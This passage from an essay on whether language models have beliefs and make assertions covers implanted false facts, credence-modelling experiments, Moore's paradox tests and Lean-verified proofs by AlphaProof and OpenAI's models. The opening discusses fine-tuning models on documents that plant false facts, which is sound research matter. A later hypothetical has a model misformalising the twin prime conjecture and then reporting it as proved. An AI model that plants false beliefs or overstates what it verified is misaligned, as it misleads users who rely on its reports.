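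Their results give the sceptic another argument about implanted facts in general. They asked models whether various things were real, including Hogwarts and a made-up place called the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Some of what looks like a new belief may therefore come from a general decline in this ability. The model trained on facts in its prompt kept most of the ability.

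### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists want to know whether attributing a belief to a model helps to predict what it will do, so they don't need to look inside it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with yes-or-no questions whose answers the model didn't know, using 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model had to judge from a patient's records whether to test for chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, the model predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

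For each case, the model received 16 separate prompts. It had to give a probability as a number in one, a rating on a five-point scale in two, and a decision in the other 13. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, the model might be told to act if the probability was above 20 per cent, to treat missing a real case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to accept a bet that gains four points if the answer is yes and loses one if it is no. An agent that maximises its expected score should act in all three versions when its credence is above 0.2, since at that point 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

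Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They call such a number a latent variable, because it has to be inferred from the answers. The probability that the model reports varies around z. The chance of a "yes" to decision j follows the rule

logit(chance of "yes") = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) and βⱼ is positive

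The ratio of α to β determines the value of z at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and a larger β makes the probability of a yes rise more steeply around that value. If β is 4 and α is 5.55, the two answers are equally likely when z is 0.2. The model then answers yes about 4 per cent of the time when z is 0.1, and almost always when z is 0.5.

The rule is restrictive because, if an answer could depend on z in any way, the digits of one number could encode all 16 answers, however incoherent they were. Since β must be positive, a higher z can only make "yes" more likely.

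They estimated α and β from some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the model's probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse, predicting the judgements from the decisions. They measured success by concordance, which is roughly how often the prediction puts two cases in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the strongest of their nine models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95. Predictions for the strongest models also remained good when the type of decision, the domain or both were new. The weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions changed with the wording. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently.

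For the best models, the reported probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. But this probability depended on the run. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before answering, differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the reported probabilities. A belief measured this way therefore belongs partly to the individual run, not only to the trained model.

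This is the best evidence so far for interpretationism about language models, but it covers only a small part of what beliefs do. A single number can represent how uncertain an agent is about a yes-or-no question, but not how its belief about that question affects its other beliefs. Because all 16 prompts concern the same unknown, they do not test, for example, whether a model that becomes more confident that a patient has kidney disease also revises its view of what caused her tiredness.

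Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A medical risk calculator that works out a percentage and compares it with a threshold would do extremely well on their test, but few people would say it has beliefs. However, the calculator's designers built it around that percentage, whereas nobody designed language models around such a number. Coherence across patients, party games and experiments is therefore more interesting in a language model than in a calculator.

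A representationalist may also doubt that the number corresponds to a single thing inside the model. *Not One Belief* reports that Miao and Ungar found two directions in a model's activations, one that predicts whether its answer is accurate and one that underlies the confidence it expresses. The two were nearly at right angles, so they are distinct, although a model's positions along them could still rise and fall together. An interpretationist can accept this as long as one number still predicts the behaviour, but someone looking for a single internal credence would have to decide which of the two directions it was.

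### Judging Moore's sentences

The remaining experiment, by Zheng and colleagues, is about assertion. They tested 12 models on 200 sentences of the form Moore noticed, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," and asked whether each sentence made sense when a woman called Robin sincerely said it. Taken together, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not make the models accept them more often, so the models were not just recognising familiar wording.

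In the worksheet version, where Robin only reads out the first half, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, it rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. When Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without, so the classroom setting did not make everything Robin said acceptable. Most of the models therefore distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it out, even when the words were the same.

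Zheng and colleagues then tested whether these judgements came from reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations that Robin might be in and asked each model how likely she would be to say each of four sentences in each one. Separately, they told the model which sentence she had said and asked how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about speakers should consider only situations in which that listener would expect a speaker to say the sentence.

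The two sets of answers matched throughout in only 4 of the 24 runs (12 models, each with and without reasoning). Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. Most of the models answered that she would say it is not safe, and would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." This fits the rule that one should assert only what one believes. But when told that she had said the second sentence, the same models considered Robin's situation a likely explanation. Reasoning made this type of mismatch more common. Some of the models mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning in more than 89 per cent of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were probably applying a rule they had learned about the paradox.

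This counts against the idea that a correct judgement about assertion shows an understanding of what speakers do. It doesn't show that the models lack beliefs, because the questions were about Robin's beliefs, not their own. People also make many correct judgements about their language without being able to derive them from a principle. The comparison with people would be more informative if Zheng and colleagues had asked human participants the same pairs of questions. The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that larger commercial models might behave differently.

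A more direct test would look for Moore's paradox in a model's own answers. The model that learned the inverse cube law comes close, since it used the law in its calculations but rejected it in someone else's text. If it did both in one answer, it would in effect be asserting the law while denying that it believed it. A person would normally notice this and withdraw the assertion or the denial, so it would be worth testing whether the model does the same without being prompted.

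## Language models combined with proof checkers

A language model may keep defending a false statement when someone challenges it. In mathematics, engineers can connect the model to a program that rejects an invalid proof, however well the model words it. The usual choice is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs. The model proposes a proof, and Lean's kernel accepts or rejects it. One component produces sentences and the other returns yes or no, much like the two machines compared at the start.

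### One theorem, step by step

Suppose a user asks such a system to show that there are infinitely many primes.

1. The informal claim is the English sentence "There are infinitely many primes."
2. The formal statement, in Lean's notation, is ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p. It means that for every natural number n there is a prime p at least as large as n.
3. The model writes a candidate proof. As in Euclid's proof, it lets p be the smallest factor above 1 of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. If n is 4, for example, n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5. The smallest factor above 1 of any number is prime. If p were less than n, it would divide n!, and since it also divides n! + 1, it would divide 1, which is impossible.
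4. The kernel checks the candidate against the formal statement and returns yes.
5. The model reports in English that there are infinitely many primes and that Lean has verified the proof.

The model computes the same function whether it is writing the formal statement, the proof or the report, and the kernel computes a different one. The theorem prover is the loop that joins them, in which the model proposes a candidate proof, the kernel checks it, and the model tries again if the kernel rejects it.

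An engineer could replace the model in this loop with a program that lists candidates in a fixed order, as the prover for Robinson arithmetic did. The system would become too slow to be useful, but it would still accept only statements that have proofs. If the engineer instead replaced the kernel with a program that always returned yes, the system would be very fast but would accept every candidate as a theorem. The model therefore largely determines which theorems the system finds. The kernel contributes no sentences of its own, but its checks justify calling the results theorems.

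A user learns much less from a rejection than from an acceptance. Suppose the model tries to prove that for every n there is a prime p greater than n, and it lets p be n! + 1 and claims that this number is always prime. The kernel will reject the proof, since 4! + 1 = 25 is not prime, but the statement is still a theorem.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a 3-billion-parameter network with the proof checker Lean. The network reads Lean's current list of assumptions and goals, suggests several tactics (short commands that each carry out a step of a proof), and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the tactics and continues from the most promising results. Lean turns a successful sequence of tactics into a single data structure,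 which Lean's kernel checks. AlphaProof rejects any tactic that relies on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof.

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. It then practised on about 80 million formal statements, which another language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. Hubert and colleagues did not need these translations to be faithful, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can usefully practise proving or disproving.

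The translation had to be faithful when Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, so a general-purpose language model suggested hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, taking two to three days over each. Its neural network and search found the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them. Together with another program's solution to the geometry problem, these proofs earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

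### What acceptance guarantees

If the kernel works correctly, its acceptance guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms by Lean's rules. According to *Mathematics and Computation*, trusting the kernel means trusting the processor, the operating system, the compiler and the kernel's own source code. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017), in *The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection*, imagine a mathematician asking a computer how she can know that no bug or hardware fault has spoiled its work. The computer tells her to inspect its code and run the program several times on different systems. When she replies that human proofs go through peer review, it gets her to admit that reviewers miss errors too. Both the kernel and human checkers can therefore make mistakes, but the kernel is far less likely to overlook a missing step.

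The kernel's acceptance of a proof does not guarantee that the axioms are true. A user can add an axiom to a Lean file, and the kernel will then accept proofs that rely on it. Adding "some number is its own successor" would make Lean inconsistent, unlike Robinson arithmetic, because Lean's principle of induction proves that no number is its own successor. The kernel would then accept a proof that 15 is prime. Lean can list the axioms that any proof uses, so readers can easily spot such an addition. The list does not show that Lean's standard axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem Lean cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

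In practice, a greater risk is that the formal statement differs from what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. A correct formal version is "for every n there is a p such that n ≤ p, and p and p + 2 are both prime". Suppose the model mistakenly adds an "if", giving "for every n there is a p such that, if n ≤ p, then p and p + 2 are both prime". This is trivial to prove. If n is above 0, p = 0 works, because n ≤ 0 is then false and a conditional with a false first part counts as true. If n is 0, p = 3 works. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, and the model might then report that it had proved the twin prime conjecture.

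Naskręcki (2026), in *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6*, warns that "a green checkmark can still certify the wrong theorem". The research organisation Epoch AI raises the same concern about a test for AI systems that uses 68 problems in Lean. It used AI to write the formal statements of 18 of them and acknowledges that errors may remain because its staff are not Lean experts.

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches an English one, because it never receives the English. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) find in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, even one that receives the English, but it doesn't prevent a careful reader from checking a single statement. A reader who knows how "if" works in logic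 can find the mistake in the twin prime example, for instance.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

Even when the formal statement is faithful, the Lean proof may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The kernel's acceptance of that proof shows that the statement is true but does not validate the original argument.

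They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that solutions to these equations can break down in a finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company said the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest statement in the Lean code needs the first m + 5, so the kernel has checked only a weaker lemma. The paper and the code also state and prove a bound on the effect of pressure differently.

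Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, an error in the paper's stronger lemma would affect the paper's argument but not the theorem. A mathematician who wants to use the lemma elsewhere still has to check it without help from the kernel.

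### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version by late November.

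OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two borrowed from it. The company also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

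A kernel would reject a proof whose conclusion depended on a wrong sign, because the faulty line would not follow from the lines before it. When a language model writes a manuscript without a Lean proof, no kernel has checked the argument, and readers have to judge it as they would an argument from a stranger. The model may be very good at mathematics, which is a reason to expect the argument to be right, but that reason depends on the model's record, whereas a kernel checks the argument itself.

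### Who asserts the theorem

The kernel is the least likely candidate for having asserted that there are infinitely many primes. Its "yes" means only that a particular proof establishes a particular formal statement. Even if this counted as an assertion, the kernel would be asserting that the statement has a proof. Someone would still have to accept the axioms and the translation to conclude that there are infinitely many primes.

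The formal statement is the same string of symbols before and after the check. Many of AlphaProof's 80 million practice statements were false, and nobody asserted them. Acceptance by the checker therefore helps mark a statement as asserted, which is the role of Frege's judgement stroke. The plain prover's record of assumptions helped in the same way.

On the grammatical view, the model asserts that there are infinitely many primes because it writes that sentence in English. But it then also asserts whatever it wrote in its failed attempts, including the claim that n! + 1 is always prime. It seems better to treat those attempts as drafts. The whole system is then a stronger candidate for making the assertion than the model alone, since it reports a result only after a check and can produce the proof when asked for its grounds. Whether it can also take responsibility for the result is disputed,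 as it is for chatbots in general.

On the commitment view, the publisher is the clearest asserter. When OpenAI released ten earlier results with Lean proofs in August 2026, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* stated that the system had generated the arguments and that "we take responsibility for their correctness". OpenAI's position on the October manuscripts is less clear. It calls them "raw research data" and warns that some of the unformalised results could have problems, as one might when introducing a collection of measurements. But it also withdraws faulty manuscripts, attaches a note explaining the gap and keeps the earlier versions public, as a journal would. On the commitment view, these practices partly undo the disclaimer.

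OpenAI went further later in October, when it announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it, and that they wanted to be convinced before releasing it. In ordinary English, unlike in logic, "the model has proved it" implies that it is true. A company that publicly announces this therefore asserts the result itself, whatever it calls the manuscript. To avoid this, it could say that the model has written what appears to be a proof.

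These announcements would be judged differently under the knowledge norm. A publisher that has a Lean proof and has carefully checked the formal statement may know that a theorem is true even if nobody on its staff understands the proof. A publisher that has only the model's prose may not know this, even if the theorem is true, and in that case it would have broken the norm by asserting the theorem. On the commitment view, the second publisher has done nothing wrong so far if it is prepared to defend the result and to withdraw it if it is refuted.

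### What believing the theorem would involve

AlphaProof's network trains on its successful proofs and learns to choose better tactics. It mainly gains a skill from them, much as a program can use modus ponens without believing it. The network's estimate of how many steps remain in a proof is slightly closer to a belief. If it predicts a short proof of a statement but not of its negation, it in a sense favours the statement. But it would also predict many steps for a true statement whose only proofs are very long, so the estimate reflects difficulty at least as much as truth.

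A better candidate would be a system that kept a library of accepted theorems, each with an English version. It would cite them in later proofs, use them to answer users' questions, and withdraw any that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's October manuscripts show something like the citing of earlier theorems, since two of the withdrawn papers failed because they relied on a third. But the company, not the system, withdrew them, just as an encyclopaedia's editors correct its entries.

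Suppose this system has stored the faulty version of the twin prime conjecture, with the English sentence "There are infinitely many twin primes" beside it. It then tries to prove that for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n². This follows immediately from the real conjecture, applied to n² + 1, but not from the stored theorem. The kernel therefore rejects every attempt to derive it from the stored theorem. A well-designed system might respond to these rejections by re-examining its translation. Relying on a theorem in later work can thus reveal a mistake that the original check could not.

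Once the system finds the mistake, it should withdraw the English sentence and anything it has inferred from that sentence. It has no reason to delete the formal theorem, which is still true and proved. To withdraw the right claims, the system needs a record that the formal statement is supposed to mean the English one, and it needs to treat that record as something that could be false. The kernel doesn't need such a record, but a system without one could meet the condition of withdrawing refuted claims only with help from people.

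The theories of belief disagree about what the system believes before it finds the mistake. A representationalist will look at what each stored sentence does. The formal sentence guides the system's proofs, so the system has a true but trivial belief. It may also falsely believe that there is a proof of the twin prime conjecture, if the English sentence or some state of the language model guides what it tells users. A dispositionalist will notice that the system says the conjecture is settled and gives advice accordingly, but cannot draw even simple consequences from it in Lean. These dispositions are mixed, like those of the model with the implanted law of gravity.

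An interpretationist can predict the system's English answers by attributing to it a belief in the conjecture, and its failures in Lean by attributing the trivial belief, but neither attribution predicts both. The interpretationist could reasonably conclude that the language model and the library are two systems with different beliefs until something makes each respond to the other's mistakes.

If the translation is correct, these differences matter less, but a dispositionalist may still ask for more than correct proofs. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove define understanding in mathematics as having the abilities that mathematicians value for the object in question, without a fixed list of them. A system that produces a correct Lean proof of a theorem may still lack some of these abilities, such as explaining the theorem, applying it to a new problem or saying which assumption matters most. On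 a similar account of belief, such a system would believe the theorem less fully than a student who could do all three but could not write a proof in Lean.
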